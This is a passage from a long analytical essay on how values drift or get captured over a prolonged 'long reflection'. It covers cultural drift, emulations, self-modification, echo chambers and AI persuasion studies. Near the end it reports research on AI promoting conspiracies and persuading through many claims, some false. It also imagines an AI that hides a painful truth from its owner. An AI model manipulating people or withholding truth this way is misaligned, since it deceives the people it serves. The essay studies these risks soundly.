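Cohort replacement can sometimes be progress rather than drift. Young people may have heard better arguments than their grandparents did, or may be more able to listen to them. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. But when values change like this, few people have ever held both the old view and the new one. The founders of the island might love their families all their lives and their distant descendants might never feel that love, so nobody would have compared the two views after holding both and approved of the change.

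### Whether societies are drifting apart

Chance would tend to move the values of separate societies in different directions. The World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples in many countries since 1981, does show countries' values moving apart. Among 76 countries surveyed at least twice by 2022, national averages diverged on 27 of the 40 values that every round of the survey covered. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and grew by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first survey of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent rounds, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

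Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, however. The largest gap has opened between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, mostly over tolerance and individual freedom, while neighbouring countries have become more alike. Random copying would not sort countries by wealth and region. Wealth alone does not explain the pattern either. Average income roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, and people in both places became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap in acceptance grew by half.

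Forty years is also a short time, and the divergence has slowed since the 1990s. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that trade, travel and shared media alone will make people's values converge. Some of these societies may be learning while others drift, or all of them may be adapting to different histories, but we can't tell which from the averages.

### Hanson's warning about cultural drift

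The economist Robin Hanson thinks modern societies have lost something that used to keep their values on track. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humans owe their success to natural selection acting on culture. People copy each other's behaviour, groups with harmful customs die out or lose ground to their neighbours, and better customs spread. This process needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in the culture itself.

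Hanson thinks selection still works well for things that one person or company can change alone, such as technology and business methods. He worries about norms that a whole society shares, such as those about marriage, parenting and what earns status. Couples who ignore these norms face heavy social penalties, so there is little variation within a culture for selection to act on. The norms improve mainly when some cultures outlast others. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary of a talk he gave in 2024, traces this idea to the biological claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

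He then argues that all the conditions this process needs have worsened over the last few centuries. Nation states forcibly reduced hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures to a few hundred, which have since merged into what he regards as a single culture of the world's elites. War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures that functioned badly, but peace and wealth now let almost all cultures survive. Differences in birth rates still favour some cultures over others, but take centuries to have much effect.

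Meanwhile, cultures face faster change. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, whereas population used to take about a thousand years to double. Societies also change their own norms more quickly, and admire the activists who push for these changes. Hanson concludes that shared norms have probably been getting steadily worse at keeping societies going, and he considers low fertility the clearest sign. He expects population and the economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every 20 years, would then become dominant within a few centuries.

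Hanson's concept of drift is broader than the copying model's. It includes campaigns by people who have reasons for what they want, as long as those reasons have little to do with a culture's survival. It also includes predictable changes, such as a return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and less religion, once the pressures that turned foragers into farmers relax. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) suggests that "maladaptive culture" may be a better name for the problem, and maintains that reason is not the main cause of changes in norms.

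If Hanson is right, this is a serious problem for the long reflection, which would deliberately create most of the conditions he worries about. Humanity would be safe, rich and at peace for thousands of years, and only people's own judgement would weed out bad norms. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has ever changed values very much. He says more of it probably wouldn't hurt, but a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection could lock in values itself.

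### Doubts about the argument

The World Values Survey provides evidence against Hanson's claim that the world now has one culture. If countries' views on obedience, divorce and sexuality have been diverging, some of the variety he considers essential still exists. He could reply that his claim is about elites, whereas the survey covers whole populations.

Merging cultures would also slow random drift, since chance has less effect in a large population. So Hanson's argument has to rest on the loss of competition between cultures, or on the influence of a small elite that everyone else copies. The 50 teachers example suggests that such an elite could have a large effect.

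Hanson's forecast of decline is more doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay by someone who interviewed him, notes that the forecast relies on economic models in which innovation depends on population size. Charles Jones, who developed one of these models, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation much less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd reached this view because he doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, though the essay points out that this would not affect the drift in values.

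A deeper objection is that values can help a society survive without being good. A society that conquers and enslaves its neighbours might outlast a peaceful one. MacAskill argues in the book that a society is not morally superior just because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. Hanson anticipates this kind of objection and replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something in the distant future should want them to be adaptive.

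This is a good reason to care whether a culture can sustain itself, but not to want it to be as adaptive as possible. People can also pass on values without having descendants, as a childless teacher does. And making a culture more adaptive might do severe harm, as Hanson acknowledges when he says that bringing back poverty, war and disease might help to restore selection. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds something circular here, since people want to save their culture for the sake of the values that, according to Hanson, are making it die out.

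Strong selection would not keep a society close to its original values either. Suppose ten islanders start a sect that forbids its members to question anything, and their numbers double every 20 years. If all their descendants stay in the sect, it will have more than 10,000 members after 200 years, as many people as first settled the island. Its values would be highly adaptive, and the islanders' reflection might end without anyone having been persuaded to give it up. The sect's success would not be evidence that it was right, and the island's founders would have good reason to make sure that enough people in each generation learned to carry on the reflection.

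## Fast, long-lived, copied and self-modifying minds

The island's founders need heirs because they will die long before the reflection ends. A digital mind might live long enough to finish it. An *emulation* would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and remember as that person does. Nobody has built one of a human being, so any account of how an emulation's values would change over time is speculation. But if emulations are possible, one person could do as much reflecting as the founders expected from twenty generations, and could copy or redesign herself along the way.

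### A thousand years in one mind

*Subjective time* is time as a mind experiences it. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. It would complete the island's 500 years of reflection in six months, and MacAskill's 10,000 years in a decade.

Hanson has tried to forecast what a society of emulations, or "ems", would be like. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. His book *The Age of Em* estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. At that speed, 10,000 subjective years would take less than four days.

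However, he estimates that an em's useful career lasts perhaps one subjective century, after which it must retire to a slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, that career would last about five weeks. Engineers could replace an em's hardware, so the limit presumably lies in the mind, which might become too set in its ways to compete with younger ones. This is a guess about minds that don't exist. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% without that condition.

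Evidence about ordinary adults supports two opposite guesses about very long-lived people. Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of permanently changing her view on some question in any two-year period, which is about the highest rate consistent with Kiley and Vaisey's estimates for a typical question. Over 1,000 years, she would have a more than 99% chance of changing it at least once. But on some questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change after 30. If the same is true of her, she might reach 1,000 with the opinions she held at 35 and a large body of thought based on them.

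Other people would find it hard to keep track of her. A friend living at human speed who visited once a week would see her once every 19 years of her life. She would mostly talk to other fast minds, which might not be very varied. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that he expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans, and to last only a few hours before they end or retire. If a million such copies voted to abolish the family, their votes would be much weaker evidence than those of a million different people, because copies of the same person are likely to make the same mistakes.

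### Losing generational renewal

In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill says that death naturally limits how long values persist. Longer lives would slow cohort replacement. In the earlier example, acceptance of a practice rose from 40% to 60% in 30 years. If adulthood lasted 600 years instead of 60, the same rise would take 300 years, and if nobody died or was born, it would never happen.

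MacAskill imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime might have lasted indefinitely. In reality, Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later.

A society could also lose this kind of renewal even if new people kept arriving. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could do this would hardly need surveillance, since the citizens would sincerely support the regime. Well-meaning parents could have the same effect on renewal if they all made sure that their children shared the moral standards of the day. If the island's founders had designed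 their children to despise shipwrecked foreigners, two centuries of sharing kitchens might not have changed the islanders' views.

If moral progress partly depends on new generations, as MacAskill suggests it might, parents would have to leave their children free to reach their own moral conclusions. But good values can also be lost when new generations replace old ones. An island where nobody died would still have some founders in year 500, who could tell younger islanders what it was like to love one's own child. If those founders had come to prefer raising children communally, they would at least be comparing it with something they had experienced.

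### Choosing one's own values

People can already change their values to some extent, for instance by finding new friends or meditating. MacAskill expects future people to change theirs much more precisely. A digital person could edit the code that stores her beliefs and preferences, and advances in neuroscience might eventually allow something similar for biological brains.

Some people would probably use self-modification to stop themselves from ever changing again. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could shake it. Someone else might make herself permanently loyal to a political party to prove her devotion. MacAskill also expects that people who aren't extremists will face social pressure to adopt an unshakeable horror of views their community finds unacceptable.

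This would make the island's competition for status more dangerous. A couple who leave their baby in the nursery for a month to impress their neighbours can regret it later. Deleting their capacity to love one child more than another would impress the neighbours more, but might leave the couple unable to regret what they had done.

A person could also lose the ability to change without making anything permanent. MacAskill's example is someone who chooses to want to obey a particular religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire. Before she adopts these desires, she can weigh them against everything else she cares about. Afterwards, they influence her decision about whether to remove them. She will probably keep them and feel that she has chosen freely, so her approval is self-ratification within one person.

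Another danger is that people who redesign themselves carefully may still leave out some of what they value. Someone listing what matters to her tends to include values she could defend in a philosophy essay, and she may forget how much she likes silly jokes. Suppose each minor value has a 95% chance of surviving each redesign. After 50 redesigns, only about 8% of her minor values would remain. A desire for more intelligence or influence would be more likely to survive, because every version of her would find it useful in making the next one. She might notice the losses and stop, or she might regard them as moral growth, much as people today regard the rejection of slavery.

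### Values outside familiar conditions

Even someone who never edited her values might find that they worked badly in a world very different from the one where she acquired them. Machine-learning systems have a similar problem. A program that learned to recognise animals from daylight photographs may fail on photographs taken at night. It may also fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake, sometimes so slightly that a person wouldn't notice.

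Human values also developed in a fairly narrow range of conditions, and they may guide people well only within that range. If so, people can judge sensibly only a small fraction of possible situations, which is a stronger claim than that they make odd judgements in rare cases.

A woman who discovered that a game on her computer had accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious would have to decide whether she may shut it down. The answer might depend on whether she saves the game first, even if she never intends to resume it, on whether another computer is running identical creatures, or on whether she could recreate these ones exactly from a short code. She may have a gut reaction to each question, but nothing in her life has tested whether such reactions are any good. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe choice either, because the computer might be able to support something much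 more valuable.

She could consider the principle that it is wrong to irreversibly destroy unique knowledge or perspectives, because this deprives the rest of society of them. This seems sensible when it allows her to pause a saved game or delete one of two identical copies. But it goes badly wrong if two isolated computers each contain one creature, and one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. That creature never had access to the other's knowledge, so it would lose nothing, and the principle gives it no reason to hold back.

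Prolonged reflection would put people in unfamiliar situations. New technology might give them power faster than they could learn to use it well, or offer pleasures that part of them couldn't resist. Reflection is also a search for convincing ideas, and a long enough search will turn up ideas that are convincing for bad reasons. Suppose one argument in every 10,000 is wrong but irresistible to a certain person. If she hears 20 new arguments a year for 50 years, she has about a 10% chance of meeting one. If she continues at that rate for 1,000 subjective years, the chance is 86%, even if nobody tries to manipulate her.

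It isn't obvious what it means for someone's values to give the wrong answer. A program can be wrong about whether a photograph shows a cat, but a person's values might seem to be the standard for judging everything else. Moral realists can appeal to an independent truth, but idealising subjectivists have to compare a person's reaction with that of her improved self. The improvement may take her far from familiar conditions, and galaxy Joe is an extreme case. If the analogy is right, subjectivists have a reason to distrust procedures that change a person so much.

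Critics of the analogy point out that, besides reacting quickly, people can reason explicitly and notice when they are confused. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image-recognition programs can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right. People can also check intuition and reasoning against each other. If a theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, a person's horror at the idea is a good reason to doubt the theory.

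These checks are useful but unreliable. The experiments on rationalisation suggest that people often use reasoning to defend intuitions they should question, and then both the reasoning and the intuition are wrong. Cults have overcome both through human persuasion alone. Even when a person correctly notices that she is confused about the creatures in her computer, she still has to decide whether to turn it off.

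Critics also note that people would need different remedies from software, because nobody can retrain a person's moral judgement on the inputs that fooled it, as engineers can with a program. It seems more promising to study which pressures distort people's thinking, and to design institutions and technologies that reduce them. In software, having several programs vote gives little protection, because adversarial examples made for one program often fool others with a different design. If human minds share weak points in the same way, a vote among copies of one person would give even less protection.

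### Drift through reinforcement

Values can also change in ordinary conditions, through small rewards. In *shard theory*, which borrows ideas from machine learning, a person's values are many separate influences on her decisions, called *shards*, each active in certain situations. When something rewarding happens, her brain strengthens the thoughts and actions it identifies as having led to it. In shard theory, value drift is a substantial change in the balance of power among the shards that are active in everyday life. This definition is broader than the one used so far, since it would include the results of an anger-management course that someone chose to take.

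Suppose an atheist called Alice falls in love with Rick, who is religious. She wants to make him happy and for him to like her. If she considered converting for his sake, her other values would make her reject the idea, so she never thinks of it in those terms. But she can think of good reasons to go to church with him. It would be respectful, it might be interesting, and she can leave if she notices she is being won over. She goes, and she enjoys the morning because she is with Rick. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that took her there, including some about religion. After a year of pleasant Sundays, religious ideas come to her easily and feel good, and eventually she converts.

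Alice changes her religion without ever deciding to, but it is unclear how much self-deception this involves. In one version of the story, the part of her that wants Rick's approval foresees that she will convert and finds excuses that the part that values atheism won't object to. But if all her values rely on the same beliefs about what will happen, the part that values atheism should be able to foresee the conversion too. In another version, Alice's mind puts together bits of possible plans that none of her values strongly oppose, and going to church happens to be one of the results, without any hidden plan to convert.

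According to the theory, an agent who understood this process could in principle protect its values, because what a reward strengthens depends on what the agent is thinking at the time. Suppose kidnappers stimulate the reward centre of a woman's brain to turn her into an addict. If she could convince herself during the stimulation that she was rescuing a puppy, it would make her kinder instead. If the kidnappers blindfolded someone and used electrical stimulation of the tongue to trick her into thinking she was eating a lollipop, she would come to like lollipops rather than the stimulation.

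People probably can't fool themselves this thoroughly. A digital mind might be able to, or it might edit its own learning process to make an exception for such events. But it would still have to know when the reward was coming. Most rewards are small, frequent and hard to predict, and an agent that ignored reality whenever it might receive one wouldn't be able to do much else. The trick also wouldn't prevent changes that don't depend on rewards, such as values lost in a redesign.

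A more practical approach is to direct one's attention. If a friend praises an essay, the writer can think about the careful work that went into it rather than the friend's approval, hoping to become more careful and not just keener to please. This is only a hunch about how the brain assigns credit. A person can also choose her situations. Before her first visit to church, Alice could have asked what a year of happy Sundays with Rick would do to her beliefs. Predicting such effects would be harder for an em that lived a thousand years, because it would have 365,000 days of small rewards to consider.

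### What tests on language models show

Researchers can't test emulations yet, but they can test *large language models*, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which in each pair was worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing. A set of 21 pairs compared every principle with every other, and the researchers checked whether a model's choices fitted any ranking of the principles. No ranking would fit if a model picked A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A.

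The models' choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets. The model gave every choice a probability of at least 90% in only 8 of those 36. The researchers also swapped the order of the two descriptions in each pair, which changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm first under one order and second from last under the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but it gave consistent results in only three of its six comparisons.

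That result is less serious than it sounds, because reversing a single close choice can change a ranking of seven principles. It also differs from the order effects among philosophers, because the models judged each pair separately, so their earlier answers couldn't influence their later ones. The experiment shows that an irrelevant detail affects the models' choices, but not that their values are path dependent.

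When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, this average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Averaging the views of many copies of an em could similarly mislead people by producing a clear ranking of values that none of the copies held.

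In an older study, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked at something closer to reflection. They call a property of a system *reflectively stable* if the system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. They worried that a model that got better at abandoning failed plans might also begin to reconsider its most basic aims. They found less stable preferences in GPT-4 than in the less capable GPT-3.5, but both models are now well out of date, and two models can't establish a trend.

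Neither study followed a model's values through a long period of reflection. Wasson and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and read each model's choice from the first word or symbol of its answer, although models that think before answering sometimes reach different conclusions.

Even much better experiments on language models would be weak evidence about emulated humans. An emulation would inherit one person's memories, attachments and habits of thought, whereas a language model has learned to continue text by many people, and its answers may vary without reflecting a commitment to any of them. Researchers could learn much more easily from an emulated founder, by giving two copies of her the same books in opposite orders and checking whether they still agreed about the family a hundred subjective years later.

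## Capture of beliefs and values by ideologies

Anyone who reflects long enough, whether an emulation or twenty generations of islanders, will come across many persuasive bad ideas. Most of these do limited damage, because someone eventually points out the problem and people change their minds. An idea is more dangerous if the people who accept it stop listening to anyone who could correct them.

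### Two conditions for capture

Capture occurs when an idea both blocks correction and spreads for reasons unrelated to its merit. Two questions help identify such cases. Would people have adopted the idea just as readily if it were wrong? And if it were wrong, how would they find out?

A lonely student joins a commune because its members are kind to her. They live far from her family, work long hours, and tell her that any doubts come from her selfish old self. This is a clear case of capture because she would have joined whatever the group taught, and she now treats each doubt as a reason to try harder.

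A state that imprisons critics of its official doctrine is almost as clear a case of capture. People profess the doctrine out of fear, whether or not it is true, and nobody can safely publish an objection. But many citizens may privately think it is nonsense. In that case, the doctrine has captured public debate but not their beliefs, though their children, who have never heard anything else, may sincerely believe it.

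Scientific consensus looks a little like capture from the outside. Most people who accept that the continents move have never examined the evidence, and geologists ignore many letters from cranks. But geologists rejected the idea for decades and accepted it in the 1960s, when evidence from the sea floor supported it. People who trust geologists rely on a process in which somebody checks the evidence and a scientist can become famous by overturning what everyone believes. That process had stopped working in Soviet genetics when geneticists lost their jobs for rejecting Trofim Lysenko's theories of heredity.

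A widower starts going to church because the congregation brought him meals after his wife died. Their kindness may be evidence of the kind of life the religion encourages, but it isn't evidence that God exists. He converts, but he still reads the religion's critics and argues with his atheist brother, and he could leave without losing his friends. The religion hasn't captured him, because he could still discover a mistake even if he converted for reasons that had little to do with the truth. In another town, members of the same religion might shun anyone who leaves. Whether an idea captures people therefore depends on how their community treats dissent as well as on the idea itself.

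It is easier to find out how a society treats people who disagree than why its ideas spread. A captured society would say that its ideas spread because they are true, and an outsider might struggle to prove otherwise. The definition doesn't require a captured person's beliefs to be false, since a cult might happen to be right about diet. It also doesn't cover every firm conviction, because someone who refuses to listen to arguments for torture may have rejected torture for good reasons.

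### Whether people copy ideas

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word *meme* in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a belief, that spreads by imitation much as genes spread by reproduction. Memes that people pass on more often become more common, whether or not they benefit anyone. An ideology could therefore capture people's beliefs and values without anyone planning it. For example, people who believe in hell have an urgent reason to convert their neighbours. If they also believe that faith is a virtue and questioning is a sin, they are less likely to give up either belief. Combinations of beliefs like this tend to last.

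The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people rarely copy ideas the way cells copy genes. A listener uses what she already knows to work out her own idea from the few sentences she hears. In his example, ten people in turn glimpse the previous person's drawing and try to reproduce it. If the first drawing is a meaningless scribble, the tenth will probably look nothing like it, but a five-pointed star will still be a star, because each person recognises it and draws a fresh one without the previous person's wobbles. In Sperber's account, forms like the star are *attractors*, towards which people's versions of an idea tend to move.

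Copying alone would have to be very accurate to preserve an ideology for long. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing on any given detail of a creed, only about 12% of the details would survive for twenty generations. A creed that lasts therefore needs either scriptures and constant repetition or content that is easy to reconstruct from fragments.

If Sperber is right, people will reshape or forget ideas that fit badly with what they know. But some bad ideas may be easy to reconstruct. People might find it natural to think that a hidden enemy causes their misfortunes, for example, and a society that had got rid of this idea might soon reinvent it. People on ten isolated islands could then all end up with the same view because it suits human minds, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the view was right.

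### Discrediting critics in advance

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes two ways people can end up believing only one side. In an *epistemic bubble*, other voices are missing, perhaps by accident. In an *echo chamber*, people hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Hearing the missing evidence can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

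Suppose Ida, an islander, is 90% confident that communal upbringing is better than family life. A visitor tells her she is wrong. Normally, she would think a visitor twice as likely to say this if she were wrong as if she were right, so her confidence should fall to about 82%. But her teacher has told her that all visitors defend the family because they suffer from a possessive illness. If she trusts him completely, she expects the visitor to object whether or not she is right, so she remains 90% confident.

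Her classmate Per thinks there is only a 50% chance that the teacher understands visitors. Per assumes that a visitor is certain to object if the teacher does understand them, and has an even chance of objecting if he doesn't. When the visitor objects, Per's confidence that the teacher understands visitors rises to 67%, so the objection makes the teacher more credible to him.

*Evidential Preemption* (Endre Begby, 2021) examines a version of this tactic in which a speaker mentions that opponents will disagree, then simply asserts her own view. Listeners normally assume that a speaker bases her belief on a large and representative sample of the evidence. When she mentions the disagreement, they can infer that she has already taken it into account, so they learn less when they encounter it later. Begby argues that this can often change how a reasonable person should treat the opponents' claims.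 *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) accepts that the tactic is probably common but disputes Begby's account of it.

If Begby is right, people can enter an echo chamber without being foolish. But the tactic has limits. Ida's teacher has prepared her for visitors who disagree, but not for one who brings detailed records of how children fared in families. To stop those records from persuading her, he would have to warn her that visitors forge records, and later perhaps that she can't trust what she sees herself. Each extra warning gives her another chance to notice that he dismisses any evidence against him.

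Some warnings that discredit other people in advance are legitimate. A doctor who tells a patient that salesmen will promise miracle cures discredits the salesmen in advance, and the patient benefits. The doctor's warning differs from an ideology's because other people can check whether the doctor's treatments work.

### Hiding opinions and punishing dissent

An ideology can also survive when few people believe in it. Social pressure can lead people to misrepresent what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Everyone who stays silent makes dissent look rarer than it is, which makes it harder for others to speak.

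Imagine 100 islanders who all privately want to bring back the family. One will say so whatever happens. Two others will speak once at least two people have, another once three have, another once four have, and so on up to the last, who will speak only after everyone else. Only one person ever speaks, and the island seems almost unanimous. But if one of the two who were waiting for two speakers became slightly braver and needed only one, there would be two speakers, then three, and soon all 100 would speak. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

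A false consensus may therefore collapse suddenly, but it may also become real if it lasts long enough. People who hide their views also keep quiet about the facts and arguments behind them, and Kuran argues that this impoverishes everyone's thinking. If one generation pretends to prefer common nurseries, its grandchildren may never hear why anyone would want anything else.

People hide their doubts and also punish others for expressing the same ones. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy (2009) tested why in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*. Participants judged wines in one experiment and an academic text in another. Some went along with a group's verdict because of social pressure, then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed with it. In a third study, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic sincerely supported the norm. So someone who is afraid of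 seeming insincere has a reason to attack dissenters, which makes others more afraid. The stakes in these experiments were low, but people presumably have stronger reasons to look sincere when they might lose their friends or go to prison.

### Committed minorities

A small group can sometimes change a whole population's behaviour by refusing to change its own. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the researchers paired people up, showed them a picture of a face, and asked each to suggest a name for it. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. After a group settled on a name, people working with the researchers began to use a different one and never gave it up.

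The confederates made up between 15% and 35% of each group. The old name survived when they were less than about 25% of the group, but most of the group switched to the new one when they were 25% or more.

A quarter of the group could win over the rest, even though the old name still worked with most partners, because participants responded mainly to their recent experience. By chance, some met several confederates in a row and tried the new name, which made it more useful for the next people they met. If there were too few confederates, participants soon drifted back to the old name, but if there were enough, the change sustained itself.

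The confederates never gave a reason for their choice, so the change had nothing to do with merit. But it wasn't capture, because another determined group could have changed the name back. Participants also had no reason to care which name won. Their views on whether to give up their children would probably have been much harder to change, and we can't infer from the experiment how large a minority that would take. Committed minorities can also work against capture, as when a few stubborn islanders keep raising their own children until others feel able to join them.

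### Whether open minds lose ground

People who are certain of their values seem to have an advantage over people who are open to argument. Someone who is sure she needs no further moral development can block every message that might change her mind, but someone who thinks she may be wrong can't do that without giving up the chance to learn. She could filter out some messages, but she would have to trust whoever chose the filter.

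Manipulation is also easier to test than a defence against it. A manipulator knows he has succeeded when his target agrees with him. But good arguments also lead people to agree, so the target's friends can't tell from her agreement alone whether she has learned something or been tricked. If people used AIs to persuade each other, an AI could learn to manipulate from clear feedback, while an AI that protected people from manipulation would need to know which changes of mind were good.

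Even a small difference between how often people become certain and how often they become open-minded could matter over a long reflection. Suppose half the islanders are open-minded and half are certain, and children take after their parents. If 1% of the open-minded become certain each year and 0.1% of the certain become open-minded, only about 23% are still open-minded after a century. In the long run the figure settles at 9%, even if the certain islanders have no better arguments than anyone else.

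These rates are invented, and certainty also has disadvantages. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how extreme ideologies might shape the future, points out that dogmatic movements find it hard to form alliances and tend to make bad decisions. The Nazis drove away many of Germany's best scientists, and their nuclear programme failed partly because they rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Open societies also attract people who want more freedom. But fanatical governments can allow clear thinking in areas such as weapons research while forbidding it elsewhere, or steal technology from their neighbours.

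These disadvantages mostly come from getting facts wrong. A regime with false beliefs about physics may lose a war, but one with a mistaken view of what parents owe their children faces no similar setback. So we shouldn't assume that open-minded people would win in the end just because they have often done well in the past.

### How hard people are to capture

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than this discussion might suggest. If listeners were easy to fool, speakers would have exploited them until listening was no longer worthwhile. He thinks people therefore evolved to compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and keep track of who has been reliable. Propaganda and political campaigns usually change few minds, and work best when they tell people what they want to hear.

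Mercier also thinks many people hold strange beliefs without taking them very seriously. In 2016, a rumour spread that a restaurant in Washington was at the centre of a child abuse ring. One believer went there with a gun, but most did very little, although people normally act when they think they know where children are in danger.

Research on cults supports him up to a point. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church in Britain. She found that about nine in ten didn't join and that most of those who did left within a few years, which suggests that the church had no irresistible method of mind control.

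This is good evidence against the idea that anyone can be talked into anything. It is less reassuring about people who grow up inside an ideology, since they have no earlier beliefs to compare it with. People who adopt a doctrine because it justifies what they already wanted to do can also lose the ability to correct it.

There is also evidence that people can give up beliefs that seem closed to argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence against them. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. The researchers have since published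 a correction archive for the study's data, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

In later studies, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied the method to theories that have fed prejudice against Jews for centuries (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*), and Costello, Rabb and colleagues applied it to theories about events that were still developing (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026).

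These results suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to their particular reasons, and so were in something more like a bubble than an echo chamber. But many people still believed after the 20% reduction, and everyone in the 2024 study had agreed to have the conversation. People whose ideology teaches them never to discuss it with outsiders would not start one. Conspiracy theories are also claims about what happened rather than values, so someone who gives up a false story about an enemy may still hate that enemy.

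### Persuasion by AI

The same method can also make people believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people were not inherently harder to mislead than to inform. However, arguments against conspiracy theories produced more large changes of mind than arguments for them, and later corrections could reverse the damage. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but the people who control a model decide whether to give it that instruction.

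*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that AI can persuade better than people can. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

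The AI's main advantage seems to be that it can write a lot quickly. It averaged 294 words a message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier large experiments also linked persuasion to factual detail, whereas results differ on how much tailoring a message to someone's personality helps.

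This is a problem for Mercier's view, though it doesn't refute it. The participants did roughly what he says people do, changing their minds when they heard what seemed to be good reasons. But they couldn't check dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour. Someone who would spot the flaws in a neighbour's two bad arguments may miss them when an AI makes forty.

But most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers, but a new donation decision about four and a half months later showed no detectable effect. So a single conversation with a persuasive AI falls far short of capture. The participants could also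 hear other views afterward. Nobody knows yet whether the effects would add up if people talked every day to an AI that always argued for the same values, or what would happen if the AI also taught them to distrust everyone else.

### Fanatics and long reflections

A long reflection would presumably include people already captured by an ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three features of fanatics: they are certain that they have the truth, they divide people into good and evil, and they will use any means, including violence, to win. The essay estimates very roughly that 500 million to 1 billion people today might qualify. The estimate relies on surveys of things like support for religious violence, and it depends heavily on where one draws the line.

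The essay argues that reflection may not cure fanatics, because many of them reject the idea that new evidence should change their beliefs. Yudkowsky's improved conditions might even make a fanatic stricter, since he may wish he were more devout and less troubled by doubt. The essay imagines a religious dictator who has had thousands of people tortured and killed. If he learned that his faith was false, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, so an AI that served his wishes might decide that he would rather not know.

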